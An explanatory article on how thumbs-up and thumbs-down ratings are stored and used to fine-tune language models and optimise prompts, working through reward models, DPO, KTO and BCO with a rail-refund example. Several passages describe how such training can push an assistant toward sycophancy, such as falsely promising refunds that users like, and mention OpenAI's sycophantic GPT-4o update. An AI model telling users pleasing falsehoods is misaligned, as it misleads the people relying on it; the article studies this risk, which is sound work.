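# Using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to fine-tune language models and improve prompts

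## How a rating becomes training data

OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude let users mark an answer with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Paid testers mark answers good or bad in much the same way. A rating is a mark of either kind on a single answer.

Developers use ratings mainly for fine-tuning and prompt optimisation. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further, changing its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Prompt optimisation searches automatically for better instructions to give the model and leaves the weights unchanged. Developers who use either method assume that a thumbs-up marks an answer worth repeating. How true this is depends on who gave the rating, what they knew and what they wanted.

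### What training and prompting change

A language model continues text. It receives a passage, the prompt, and computes a probability for each token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the passage and runs the model again until the answer ends. If x is the prompt and y the answer, made up of tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, the probability of the whole answer is

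p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Training adjusts the weights so that this probability rises for some texts and falls for others.

Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text, which makes it fluent, but it does not yet behave like an assistant. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model at this stage. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it named George W. Bush and then kept generating text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations and a convention on plant varieties.

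Post-training turns the raw model into an assistant. OpenAI described its procedure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company first fine-tunes the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses to prompts, a set of reward signals scores them, and training updates the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI's signals cover, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The relative importance of the signals shapes the resulting model.

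Ratings mostly provide information about the last item on that list. Lambert distinguishes training on human preferences, which largely affects style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, from a newer kind of reinforcement learning for tasks whose answers a program can check, such as sums. Preference data are noisier, and the reward is often only a stand-in for the real goal.

A system prompt is a block of instructions that an assistant's operator places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. The model receives it with every request. In the notation above, fine-tuning changes the function p, while a new system prompt changes x. Changing the prompt is much quicker. When OpenAI had to correct an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, it changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night, but restoring the earlier model took about 24 hours.

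### One click on a refund answer

Suppose a rail company runs a support assistant on a language model, with its refund rules in the system prompt. Under these rules, passengers get compensation for delays of 30 minutes or more. A passenger whose train arrived 20 minutes late asks for the fare back. The assistant correctly replies, "You are not entitled to a refund," and the passenger presses thumbs-down.

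The company's software now stores a rated answer, which consists of the prompt, the answer and the rating. Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, part of the manual for a widely used open-source training library, describes the layout. One column holds the prompt, which for a chat is the conversation up to that point. Another holds the completion, which is the model's answer. The third holds a label, either true or false. In this example the label is false because the user gave the answer a thumbs-down, even though what it said was correct.

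The data has no column for the reason behind the passenger's rating. The passenger may have thought the answer was wrong, or believed it and hated the rule. The answer may also have been too curt or failed to mention the complaints procedure when it should have, and either would be a real fault. These problems need different fixes.

A thumbs-down alone doesn't distinguish between different kinds of failure. In *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (Xu, Ung and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers talked to chatbots, most of which could search the internet, and said after every reply whether it was satisfactory and, if not, what had gone wrong. In the training portion of the first round, they found fault with 18,655 of 38,523 replies. They attributed 28% of those failures to a poor search query, 37% to poor use of good search results, and 35% to something else in the response. Feedback about the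 particular component at fault improved the chatbots more than feedback about the final response alone, though simple good/bad marks were still useful.

For the refund answer, the more serious mistake is to confuse being correct with being welcome. That answer was correct but unwelcome. Others are both correct and welcome ("your train was 40 minutes late, so here is the claim form"), and some are wrong but welcome. If the assistant had told the same passenger that the money would arrive in five days, it would probably have earned a thumbs-up, because the passenger would have rated the promise long before finding out that it was false. The rating shows whether the passenger liked the answer, and it reflects correctness only to the extent that the passenger knows the rules and is willing to apply them against their own interest.

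When someone asks for a spreadsheet formula, they can try it at once, so a thumbs-down is good evidence about whether the formula is correct. Ratings are a less reliable guide to correctness when the user can't check the answer or has a stake in what it is. The rail company could check the refund answer against its own timetable and ticket records, without relying on anyone's opinion for that part of the reply.

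### Five uses for the same record

A developer can keep only the answers that got a thumbs-up and fine-tune the model to imitate them. Xu and colleagues did this with replies that crowdworkers had marked good, combining them with better replies that the crowdworkers had written. This method discards answers with a thumbs-down, so it doesn't train the model against correct refusals that users disliked, such as "You are not entitled to a refund". But the training set then lacks those refusals and keeps any false promises that users liked, so the model will refuse too rarely.

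The ratings can also train a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate an answer. Xu and colleagues trained a network with 311 million weights to classify a reply as satisfactory or not, given the conversation. They used it in two ways. In reranking, the chatbot generated several candidate replies and the user received the highest-scoring one, which helps only if at least one candidate is good. In reward-based training, they fine-tuned the chatbot on the highest-scoring candidates so that its first drafts improved too. A reward model can score answers that nobody has rated, but it can also spread errors to those answers. If enough passengers mark down refusals, the predicted score of every refusal falls, including those to passengers who would have accepted one.

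Other current methods, such as KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) and BCO (Binary Classifier Optimization), skip the reward model and train directly on the triples, making good answers more probable and bad ones less probable. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, KTO needs only a prompt, a completion and a true-or-false label for each example. Xu and colleagues tested an older, related method called DIRECTOR, which gives the model a second output that estimates, token by token, whether a reply is heading towards a good or a bad rating. The model combines this estimate with the ordinary probabilities as it writes the reply. Trained on the same good/bad labels, DIRECTOR beat both reranking and reward-based training. Methods of this kind learn directly from negative ratings, including mistaken ones, so a mistaken thumbs-down makes the refund sentence itself less probable.

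Prompt optimisation uses the record to revise the prompt, leaving the model's weights unchanged. In *Getting started with datasets*, a guide for software developers, OpenAI described a table of model outputs with one column for a Good/Bad rating and another for a written critique. An automatic prompt optimiser used both. (OpenAI scheduled the platform that included this tool to close on 30 November 2026.) Given a batch of poorly rated refund conversations, an optimiser might add an instruction to explain the 30-minute rule and point to the complaints procedure, or it might add one to avoid refusing refunds. Staff can catch the second instruction by reading the new prompt, but they couldn't find a similar change by reading the weights of a fine-tuned model.

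The last use is evaluation, in which developers use ratings to choose between versions of a system rather than to change it directly. They often run an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions. OpenAI compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts in such tests, along with side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. In a test like this, an assistant that tells passengers the truth about refunds can lose to one that doesn't.

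The uses can also be combined, which makes an error they share hard to detect. In the work of Xu and colleagues, crowdworkers marked 52% of replies good in the training portion of the first round and 56% in the second, after the researchers had retrained the chatbots on the first round's feedback. The rise could reflect better replies, but a model that had merely learned to please crowdworkers would produce the same result. Distinguishing between these explanations requires another measure, such as a check of the facts.

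### Rating one answer or comparing two

Much of the research on learning from human judgement uses pairwise preferences instead of thumbs ratings: a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Hugging Face stores each comparison as a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Its trainer for DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), a method that learns directly from such pairs, requires this format. Its KTO and BCO trainers accept either pairs or individually rated answers.

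Comparing a pair of answers removes differences between raters. Suppose a passenger's satisfaction with answer y to question x is a(x) + b(x, y), where a is how good the news is and b is how well the answer delivers it, and suppose rater i presses thumbs-up whenever the total exceeds a personal threshold tᵢ. A single rating then depends on all three quantities, so a strict rater or bad news can produce a thumbs-down for a well-written answer. If the same rater compares answers y₁ and y₂, the threshold and the news are the same for both, so the choice depends only on whether b(x, y₁) is greater than b(x, y₂).

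*Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. Its builders chose votes over scores because they found it difficult to set a consistent grading standard across so many people. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) cites research on search engines in which assessors agreed more often when they compared two documents than when they graded each one separately. However, those assessors were judging the relevance of documents and had no personal stake in the outcome.

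Comparing two answers solves the rail company's problem only when both give the passenger the same news. If both refuse the money, one tactfully and the other bluntly, the passenger's choice shows whether they prefer tact. But if one answer falsely promises the money, the passenger may prefer it because of the news, which is also why a single refusal got a thumbs-down.

Pairs also take more work to collect, because somebody must generate a second answer and the user must read it. The number of judgements needed to compare every pair among n answers grows with the square of n. A vote for one answer also cannot show that both are poor, which is presumably why *Chatbot Arena* added a "both are bad" button. Assistants ordinarily give one answer at a time, so most operators have single ratings rather than pairs. Hugging Face supplies code that splits a pair into two single rated answers, labelling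 the chosen one true and the rejected one false, even if both were poor. It offers no code for the reverse, since a single rated answer comes with no second answer to compare it with.

### Users, paid annotators and experts

Only the user who asked a question knows what they meant by it, whether the reply made sense to them and, later, whether its advice worked. However, ordinary users rate when they feel like it, follow no instructions, and often ask because they do not know the answer.

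Paid annotators follow a common set of instructions and can rate every reply, as the crowdworkers did for Xu and colleagues. They have little stake in the outcome, so they aren't tempted to mark down a reply for giving bad news, but they also have less reason to look closely. Those crowdworkers chose between two tasks drawn at random from a prepared list, so someone who asked the chatbot which gravel to buy for a driveway may not have had a driveway. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and its accompanying answers, Google's trained reviewers assess whether Gemini's responses were low quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones for the models to learn from.

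OpenAI advises developers who lack expertise in a specialised subject to have an expert do the rating. A fares specialist at the rail company would mark the refund answer good, perhaps with a note about its tone, but can't report how the passenger experienced reading it. The expert and the passenger are partly answering different questions, so they can disagree without either being mistaken.

### What companies may do with a rated conversation

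A rating covers one answer, but the company usually keeps far more than that answer. The rail company stores its passengers' ratings in its own logs. According to *Data controls in ChatGPT*, OpenAI does not by default train on data that business customers send through its API. People who use the big assistants directly, on personal accounts, send their conversations to the model's maker, and rating an answer there can override a privacy setting.

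In November 2026, data sharing was on by default for OpenAI's Free, Plus and Pro plans, but users could turn it off. If someone who has turned it off presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may still use the entire conversation for training, an exception it also states in *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Business customers can choose to share feedback from the Playground, OpenAI's page for trying out models. If they do, OpenAI says, their staff see a thumbs-down button that lets them submit the conversation up to that point, including uploaded files.

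When the "Keep activity" setting is off, Google does not train its models on a user's new chats unless the user submits feedback. Submitting feedback sends Google the last 24 hours of the user's chats, including any uploads and data from connected apps. Human reviewers read this material, and Google may use it to develop its machine-learning technology. Google keeps the reviewed material for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account.

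Anthropic has the most definite policy on training with user feedback. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) reports that the company moved that year from asking users to opt in to training to letting them opt out, with an exception for reported content. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) state that even after an opt-out the company "will use" material for training when the user gives feedback on it. A comparison of policy versions by ConductAtlas shows that the privacy policy in force since July 2026 keeps this exception. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores the whole related conversation for up to five years and separates it from the user's identity before using it. Unlike Google, it leaves out raw content from connected services unless the user copied it into the chat. The business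 version of *Is my data used for model training?* applies the feedback rule to companies whose data Anthropic does not train on by default, so one employee's rating can make a conversation available for training, although the owner of a company account can disable the rating buttons.

These documents describe what the companies allow themselves to do, and only occasionally what they actually do. When a user has opted out, only the conversations they chose to rate reach a training set, apart from exceptions such as safety reviews. A correct refusal is therefore included, along with the rest of the exchange, if it makes a passenger angry enough to press thumbs-down, but not if the passenger shrugs and closes the window.

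## Training a model on single rated answers

Fine-tuning works by gradient descent. The developer chooses a loss, a number that falls as the model does better on the training data. Software calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this with the next batch of examples. With rated answers, the choice of loss determines how strongly a thumbs-up raises the answer's probability, p(y | x), how strongly a thumbs-down lowers it, and at what point each effect stops.

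### Imitating the liked answers

The simplest loss uses only liked answers. For each of them it is

−log p(y | x)

where log is the natural logarithm. An answer to which the model gives a probability of one half has a loss of 0.7, and one at 1% has a loss of 4.6. Training lowers the loss by making each liked answer more probable.

Because probabilities sum to one, making liked answers more likely lowers the total probability of all other answers, but it does not specifically target the disliked ones. If the rail assistant sometimes invents a goodwill voucher and testers give those answers a thumbs-down every time, training the model to imitate only the liked answers does not use those ratings.

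One obvious fix is to reverse the sign of the loss for disliked answers, which trains the model to lower log p(y | x). But log p(y | x) has no lower bound, so training can keep reducing the loss by making one bad answer ever less probable. Good answers get worse too, because all answers depend on the same weights. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested a linear loss of this kind, and the model scored 6.1 on a set of hard reasoning tasks, compared with 52.6 using their own method.

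Conditional fine-tuning avoids the problem by training the model to imitate both liked and disliked answers. The developer puts a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each answer during training, then supplies the "good" marker when the model is in use. The model learns what the "bad" marker means from the disliked answers, but training does not directly make bad answers less likely.

### A reward model and a penalty for drifting

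A reward model can also learn from both kinds of rating. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score s(x, y). The logistic function, σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t), turns the score into a predicted probability of a thumbs-up. The usual loss for a two-way classifier like this is binary cross-entropy:

liked answer: −log σ(s(x, y))

disliked answer: −log [1 − σ(s(x, y))]

A score of 2 corresponds to a predicted thumbs-up probability of 0.88. The loss is then 0.13 if the rater pressed thumbs-up and 2.13 if the rater pressed thumbs-down. If 30% of the ratings for an answer are thumbs-up, the average loss is lowest when the predicted probability σ(s) is 0.3, so a well-trained reward model estimates the approval rate among people who rate.

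The developer then fine-tunes the language model to write high-scoring answers. Chasing the score alone can ruin qualities that the reward model does not measure well, such as grammar, so the usual objective includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the model as it was before this training. Training maximises

average of s(x, y) − β × KL(p ‖ p₀)

where p is the model in training, p₀ is the reference model, and β is a positive number that the developer sets. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average of log [p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)] over answers that p generates, and it is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise.

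This objective has an exact solution:

p(y | x) = p₀(y | x) × e^(s(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference model gives the late passenger the correct refusal 90% of the time and a false promise of money 10% of the time. A reward model trained on angry passengers' ratings scores the refusal −1 and the promise +1. With β = 1, the best model under this objective makes the false promise 45% of the time, and with β = 0.5 it does so 86% of the time. The penalty limits how far a mistaken reward can move the model, but it doesn't prevent the false promise from becoming more likely.

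Bad news does not change the best p if it lowers the score of every possible answer to a question by the same amount, because Z(x) cancels the change. A reward model could in principle learn that passengers with short delays press thumbs-down whatever the assistant writes, and reinforcement learning would then favour the most tactful refusal. To learn this, the reward model needs ratings of varied answers to similar questions. If the assistant has always refused in the same words, the ratings cannot show whether passengers dislike the rule or the wording.

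Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real model, because it sums over every possible answer. Developers therefore approximate the solution with reinforcement learning, typically using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Ethayarajh and colleagues describe this as slow and often unstable. It also takes a lot of memory. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) lists four components that must be loaded at once: the model in training, the reference model, the reward model and a value function, which predicts future reward.

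### Why DPO needs two answers

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023 to do without the separate reward model. Their starting point is the exact solution above, rearranged to give the reward:

s(x, y) = β × r(x, y) + β log Z(x), where r(x, y) = log [p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)]

The quantity r is the log-ratio, and it measures how much more probable the answer has become since training began. A language model and its reference thus already imply a reward for every answer, apart from the unknown term β log Z(x), which depends only on the prompt. When a rater has preferred answer y₊ to answer y₋ for the same prompt, subtracting one reward from the other removes that term. The DPO loss for the pair is

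−log σ(β r(x, y₊) − β r(x, y₋))

and training lowers it by widening the gap between the two log-ratios.

With only one rated answer, there is no second answer's log-ratio to subtract. KTO and BCO instead compare the log-ratio of the liked or disliked answer with a number called a reference point.

### The KTO loss

The log-ratio starts at zero because the model and its reference are identical at first. A value of 2 means the model is now about 7.4 times (e²) as likely to give the answer as before. The log-ratio can grow much larger because it adds up over tokens. A 200-token answer has a log-ratio of 60 if each token has become 35% more probable.

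For a rated answer with log-ratio r, the KTO loss is

liked answer: w₊ × [1 − σ(β(r − z))]

disliked answer: w₋ × [1 − σ(β(z − r))]

Here z is the reference point, w₊ and w₋ are the weights for liked and disliked answers, and β sets how quickly the curve flattens on either side of z. The loss falls as r rises above z for a liked answer or drops below z for a disliked one. Each example's loss stays between zero and its weight, so no single example can lower the loss without limit.

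Take a weight of 1, β = 0.1 and z = 1. A liked answer with log-ratio 2 gives β(r − z) = 0.1, and σ(0.1) is about 0.525, so the loss is about 0.475. The strength of the push on log p(y | x) is the slope of the loss,

w × β × σ(β(r − z)) × [1 − σ(β(r − z))]

which comes to 0.1 × 0.525 × 0.475, or about 0.025. That is almost the maximum, which the method reaches at r = z. At a log-ratio of 60 the same calculation gives about 0.0003. A thumbs-down at the same log-ratio has equal force in the opposite direction.

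The shape of this curve comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes. In this theory, people see an outcome z as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point z₀, become less sensitive to differences further from that point, and feel losses more strongly than gains. In experiments with monetary gambles, Tversky and Kahneman fitted the median participant's value for a gain as (z − z₀)^0.88 and for a loss as −2.25 × (z₀ − z)^0.88. A gain of $100 has a value of about 58 and a loss of $100 about −129. Ethayarajh and colleagues kept the reference point and this declining sensitivity. They replaced the power function, which is numerically unstable in training, with the logistic function, and the factor of 2.25 with the two weights.

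In normal use, KTO keeps little of the psychology in prospect theory. The weights on gains and losses are both 1 by default, which removes the aversion to losses, and the recommended settings weight gains slightly more than losses. The outcome in KTO is a log-ratio, which raters never see. Ethayarajh and colleagues think that people almost certainly value text differently from money. Prospect theory explains where the formula came from, but only its results in training models can justify using it.

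### Estimating the reference point

In theory, z is the KL divergence between the model in training and the reference model, which is the average log-ratio of the answers the model would currently give. A log-ratio of 2 is therefore high only if the average is below 2. Computing z this way is slow because it requires generating new answers at every training step.

KTO uses an estimate that takes less compute. Within a small batch, it pairs each prompt with the next prompt's answer, and the last prompt with the first answer, so a question about refunds might get an answer about bicycles. It sets z to the average log-ratio of these mismatched pairs, or to zero if the average is negative. If four pairs have log-ratios of 1.5, −0.5, 2 and 1, then z = 1. The matching answers would be a poor sample because people have marked them as good or bad and their log-ratios tend to be extreme.

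Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is biased. They defend it partly by arguing that people's own reference points are also biased, towards whatever they have rated recently. A more practical defence is that removing z lowered scores by about four points on each of two reasoning benchmarks. They also say developers can safely leave z at zero if they have already fine-tuned the reference model on the same liked answers.

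The estimate of z depends on how many examples the software processes together. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* recommends at least four per step and warns that combining many smaller steps into one update does not repair a poor estimate. The library also offers a loss called APO-zero, which doesn't need the estimate, for developers who believe the liked answers are better than what the model would normally write.

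Ethayarajh and colleagues explain the reference point, z, with a thought experiment. If the model raises the probability of a liked answer in a blunt way, z rises too and the loss does not improve, so the model must learn what made the answer good. The mathematics only partly supports this, because training treats z as a fixed number when it computes the gradient. This means z changes the size of each answer's gradient but never its direction. A thumbs-up always raises the probability of the answer it marks, including the parts that had nothing to do with why the rater liked it.

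### Why KTO nearly ignores extreme cases

The push falls from 0.025 to 0.0003, becoming about ninety times weaker. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that an example's influence on the weights tends to zero as the log-ratio tends to plus or minus infinity, provided that the gradient of log p(y | x) stays bounded. For a liked answer that is already very probable, this only avoids unnecessary updates. The effect matters more when the rating contradicts the rest of the training.

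Suppose fares specialists have rated thousands of answers, and training has raised the log-ratio of the standard refusal to 60. If a tester then presses thumbs-down by mistake, KTO gives the rating a force of only 0.0003, so it barely changes the model. The same mistake at a log-ratio near z would have had full force. Now suppose that a rare type of ticket does entitle its holder to a refund after 20 minutes. The correct answer for that ticket contradicts everything else the model has learned, so its log-ratio may be −58, and a thumbs-up on it also has a force of only 0.0003. The model doesn't learn the exception, because the loss can't distinguish it from a mistaken rating.

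KTO's protection against wrong ratings also takes time to develop. At the start of training every log-ratio is zero, so every rating, right or wrong, has close to its maximum effect on the model. Later, KTO discounts ratings that conflict with what the model learned from earlier ones. If most passengers mark down a correct refusal, its log-ratio falls, and KTO eventually discounts the ratings of the few who marked it fairly.

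Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower β and more passes through the data when the model fails to learn hard cases. A lower β keeps the push stronger at large log-ratios. At a log-ratio of 60, the push is 92% of its maximum with β = 0.01, compared with about 1% with β = 0.1. But a lower β also strengthens the push from the mistaken thumbs-down. As β shrinks, the push becomes nearly the same for every answer, so KTO trained on likes alone becomes plain imitation with smaller steps. Ethayarajh and colleagues found similar average results for these two methods at β = 0.01.

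Advice conflicts on the learning rate, the number that multiplies every change to the weights. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend starting KTO at 5 × 10⁻⁶, ten times the usual setting for DPO on a model with 8 billion weights. Hugging Face advises that the rate should typically not exceed 1 × 10⁻⁶ when β = 0.1. If the rate is too high, liked answers become less probable along with the disliked ones, which a developer can watch for during training.

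### When dislikes outnumber likes

Deployed systems seldom collect equal numbers of likes and dislikes. Let n₊ be the number of liked answers and n₋ the number of disliked ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that

(w₊ × n₊) / (w₋ × n₋) lies between 1 and 1.5

If the rail company has 2,000 likes and 8,000 dislikes, it can set w₋ to 1 and w₊ to between 4 and 6. Hugging Face gives a slightly narrower range, with a ratio of weighted likes to weighted dislikes of up to 4/3. Both ranges come from experience rather than theory. In the experiments of Ethayarajh and colleagues, a ratio of 4 to 3 worked best on one mixture of datasets and 1 to 1 on another.

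The weights affect more than the balance of the totals, because they change which answers the training treats as good. Suppose a share q of the ratings for some answer are likes. At any given log-ratio, a like and a dislike push equally hard apart from their weights, so KTO raises the answer's probability when

q × w₊ > (1 − q) × w₋

With equal weights, training rewards an answer only if more than half of its raters like it. With w₊ = 4, the threshold falls to 20%, which is the share of likes in the rail company's data as a whole. Balancing the totals therefore rewards answers that are liked more often than average. This is a sensible standard for a company whose customers mostly click when they are annoyed, but it also makes one mistaken thumbs-up for a false promise count as much as four thumbs-downs.

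Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a ratio below 1 for tasks where avoiding bad output matters most, such as preventing toxic language. This makes sense if the dislikes mark harmful answers. At the rail company, many dislikes mark correct refusals, so giving dislikes more weight would make the assistant less willing to refuse.

### BCO: the language model as its own classifier

Jung and colleagues returned to binary cross-entropy. In BCO the classifier's score is βr, the reward that the language model itself implies, minus a shift δ:

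liked answer: −log σ(βr − δ)

disliked answer: −log σ(−(βr − δ))

This method uses the reward-model loss described earlier, but it trains the language model itself, rather than a separate classifier, to tell liked answers from disliked ones.

Their main theorem connects this loss to DPO. Let a be the reward βr of a preferred answer and b that of a rejected answer to the same prompt, and set δ to zero for the moment. Since −log σ(t) = log(1 + e^−t), the two BCO losses add up to the logarithm of

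(1 + e^−a) × (1 + e^b) = 1 + e^−a + e^b + e^(b−a)

The DPO loss for the pair is the logarithm of 1 + e^(b−a). The extra terms e^−a and e^b are always positive, so the BCO loss is always larger. Reducing the BCO loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss, without using any term that contains both answers.

As an upper bound on the DPO loss, the BCO loss is informative only if it is low. Subtracting the same δ from the liked answer's reward a and the disliked answer's reward b leaves the DPO loss unchanged, since a − b stays the same, but it changes the extra terms in the BCO loss to e^−(a−δ) and e^(b−δ). Their product is fixed, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, at δ = (a + b)/2. With a = 3 and b = 1, the DPO loss is 0.13, and the BCO loss is 1.36 without a shift and 0.63 with δ = 2. Real training data has no pairs, so BCO sets δ halfway between the average reward of all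 liked answers and the average reward of all disliked ones, and smooths it with a running average. The theorem does not show that BCO and DPO produce the same model, because a model that minimizes the upper bound may not minimize the DPO loss.

BCO and KTO treat surprising ratings in opposite ways. The table shows how strongly each method pushes on log p(y | x) for β = 0.1, weights of 1, a KTO reference point of 1 and the equivalent BCO shift of 0.1.

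| Rating | Log-ratio | Push in KTO | Push in BCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | −58 | 0.0003 | 0.100 |
| Thumbs-up | 2 | 0.025 | 0.048 |
| Thumbs-up | 60 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| Thumbs-down | −58 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| Thumbs-down | 2 | 0.025 | 0.052 |
| Thumbs-down | 60 | 0.0003 | 0.100 |

Under BCO, the thumbs-up for the rare ticket and the tester's mistaken thumbs-down both have their full effect. Jung and colleagues recommend BCO to anyone who wants to treat all examples equitably, which is good advice to the extent that the ratings are accurate.

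The methods also handle disagreement between raters differently. For one answer considered on its own, with equal weights and q again its share of likes, the pushes in KTO add up to β(2q − 1) × σ × (1 − σ), where σ stands for σ(β(r − z)). The sign of this sum depends only on whether most raters like the answer, so if 40% like a refusal, KTO keeps making it less probable, though ever more slowly. The sum for BCO is β(q − σ), where σ now stands for σ(βr − δ). It reaches zero when σ = q, so BCO stops once the implied classifier gives the refusal a 40% chance of a thumbs-up.

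Jung and colleagues also object to KTO's rule that z can't be negative. KTO defines z as the average log-ratio over answers the current model would write, which is never below zero. But it estimates z from stored answers, which can behave more like answers from the reference model. The average over the reference model's answers is never above zero, and it has to fall as the two models separate. When the estimate drops below zero, KTO sets z to zero, which they think keeps the model too close to its reference. The shift in BCO can be negative.

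Experiments have given mixed results on which loss trains better models. When Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced 1 − σ with −log σ in KTO, scores on two reasoning benchmarks fell by 9 to 11 points. But Jung and colleagues found that BCO, which uses −log σ with a different reference point, outperformed KTO.

### Likes and dislikes that come from different questions

The proof for BCO assumes two answers to the same prompt. Single ratings meet this assumption only on average, and only if the liked and disliked answers come from similar prompts, which they often don't. Hugging Face gives the example of a model that is good at writing and poor at coding. Its likes come mostly from writing requests and its dislikes from coding requests. A classifier trained on such data can separate liked from disliked answers by recognising the topic, without learning much about what makes an answer good.

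The first version of BCO, from 2024, corrected for this by weighting each disliked answer by

P(liked | x) / P(disliked | x)

the odds that an answer to prompt x gets a thumbs-up. When the two sets are equally large, this ratio shows how much more common the prompt is among the likes than among the dislikes, so the weighted dislikes have the same mix of prompts as the likes. Jung and colleagues estimated the odds by turning each prompt into a list of numbers with a small text model and fitting eight simple classifiers to the result.

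For the rail company, this would reduce the harm from dislikes prompted by bad news. If refund questions after short delays get a thumbs-up 10% of the time, a dislike there receives a weight of one ninth. If questions about where to find the claim form get one 80% of the time, a dislike there receives a weight of 4. The higher weight is appropriate because a disliked answer to an easy question is probably flawed. However, the correction reduces the weight of dislikes on any topic that attracts many of them, even when the cause is poor answers rather than bad news. In Hugging Face's example, it would give the least weight to complaints about code, where the model most needs to improve.

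The version that Jung and colleagues published in 2025 omits the correction but keeps the reward shift. Hugging Face's software still includes the correction as an option.

### Changes to the methods since 2025

Some later work varies how much each rating counts in training. *ToolRec* (2026) trains the component of a phone assistant that suggests queries, using only clicks as feedback. A click is reasonable evidence that the user wanted the suggestion, but people ignore suggestions for many reasons. The method gives each example two scores, one for confidence in the user's signal and one for the suggestion's usefulness to the system. It weights the KTO loss by the larger score after a click and by the smaller one after no click. A company could do the same with thumbs-downs if it had independent evidence about the answer, such as a check against the timetable.

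Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, deal with dislikes that are partly wrong. They adapt a model to one person by treating that person's own texts as liked and other people's texts as disliked. Much of what other people write is perfectly good, so a plain BCO loss would punish ordinary competence. Their solution treats the disliked set as a mixture, in which a share α resembles the liked texts and the rest is truly unlike them. Let A be the average loss from treating the disliked set as disliked, and B the average loss from treating the liked set as disliked. The loss on the truly different part is then

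(A − α × B) / (1 − α)

If A = 0.8, B = 1 and α = 0.3, this gives 0.71. Training replaces any negative result with zero, because a flexible model could otherwise exploit negative values. The subtraction seems to suit thumbs-downs too, since some of them fall on good answers. But it assumes that the good answers among the dislikes look like the good answers among the likes. The rail company's correct refusals don't meet this assumption, because hardly any refusals get a thumbs-up.

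Ma and colleagues also change how BCO computes its shift, δ. Jung and colleagues define δ so that the average for liked answers and the average for disliked answers have equal weight. Ma and colleagues describe the standard method as averaging both kinds of answer together within each batch, which moves δ towards the average of the more numerous kind. They instead keep a separate running average for each kind and set δ to the midpoint.

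Another weakness of stored ratings is that they describe answers from an earlier model. Reinforcement learning scores answers that the current model has just written, and it generally performs better. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) uses prospect theory to suggest that fresh answers work better because they come closer to the range of outputs people perceive the model as capable of producing. The paper builds that perceptual distortion into KTO, DPO and the reinforcement-learning method GRPO by training selectively on the data. The modified versions matched training on fresh answers while using only stored ones, and ran up to six times faster. This may be the most useful recent change for a company with a log of old thumbs ratings, although it doesn't correct wrong ratings.

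Other researchers have extended KTO to new kinds of model and feedback. *KTO* left open how to handle models that give no explicit probability for an answer, such as diffusion models, which refine a whole output over several steps. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applies the method to diffusion language models. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps a KTO loss with one good-or-bad label for a whole program and adds feedback from running its individual functions. A single label pushes every token of an answer in the same direction, so when one bad line makes a program fail, training also makes its correct functions less likely. Feedback on each function can narrow down which code caused the failure.

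## What wrong, missing and biased ratings do in theory

The training methods described so far treat the stored label as correct. The label can mislead because someone pressed the wrong button, because the people who didn't rate the answer felt differently from those who did, or because raters as a group like something the developer doesn't want. Collecting more ratings can make up for random slips, but not for the other two problems.

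### Random errors

Let q be the share of people who would approve of an answer, and let a share e of ratings come out reversed at random. The observed share of thumbs-ups is

q × (1 − e) + (1 − q) × e = e + (1 − 2e) × q

Suppose each rating has a probability e of being flipped. When e is 0.2, answers with true approval of 90% and 80% get thumbs-up ratings 74% and 68% of the time on average. The errors multiply the gap by 1 − 2e, shrinking it from 10 points to 6, but the better answer stays ahead as long as e is below one half. When e is one half, every answer averages 50% thumbs-up regardless of its true approval.

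A smaller gap takes more ratings to detect. Without errors, 100 ratings of each answer are enough to make the expected gap twice its standard error, the typical size of chance variation. With e = 0.2 it takes about 456, partly because shares nearer to 50% vary more. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) derived a similar increase for pairwise preferences. Under simplifying assumptions about the model, a version of DPO that corrects for random flips needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pairs as DPO with clean labels. That is 2.8 times as many at e = 0.2 and 25 times at e = 0.4.

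*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested random error in a set of 300,000 labels, 33.6% of which differed from their noiseless versions. The results followed the same mathematical trend as with clean labels, but slightly less closely.

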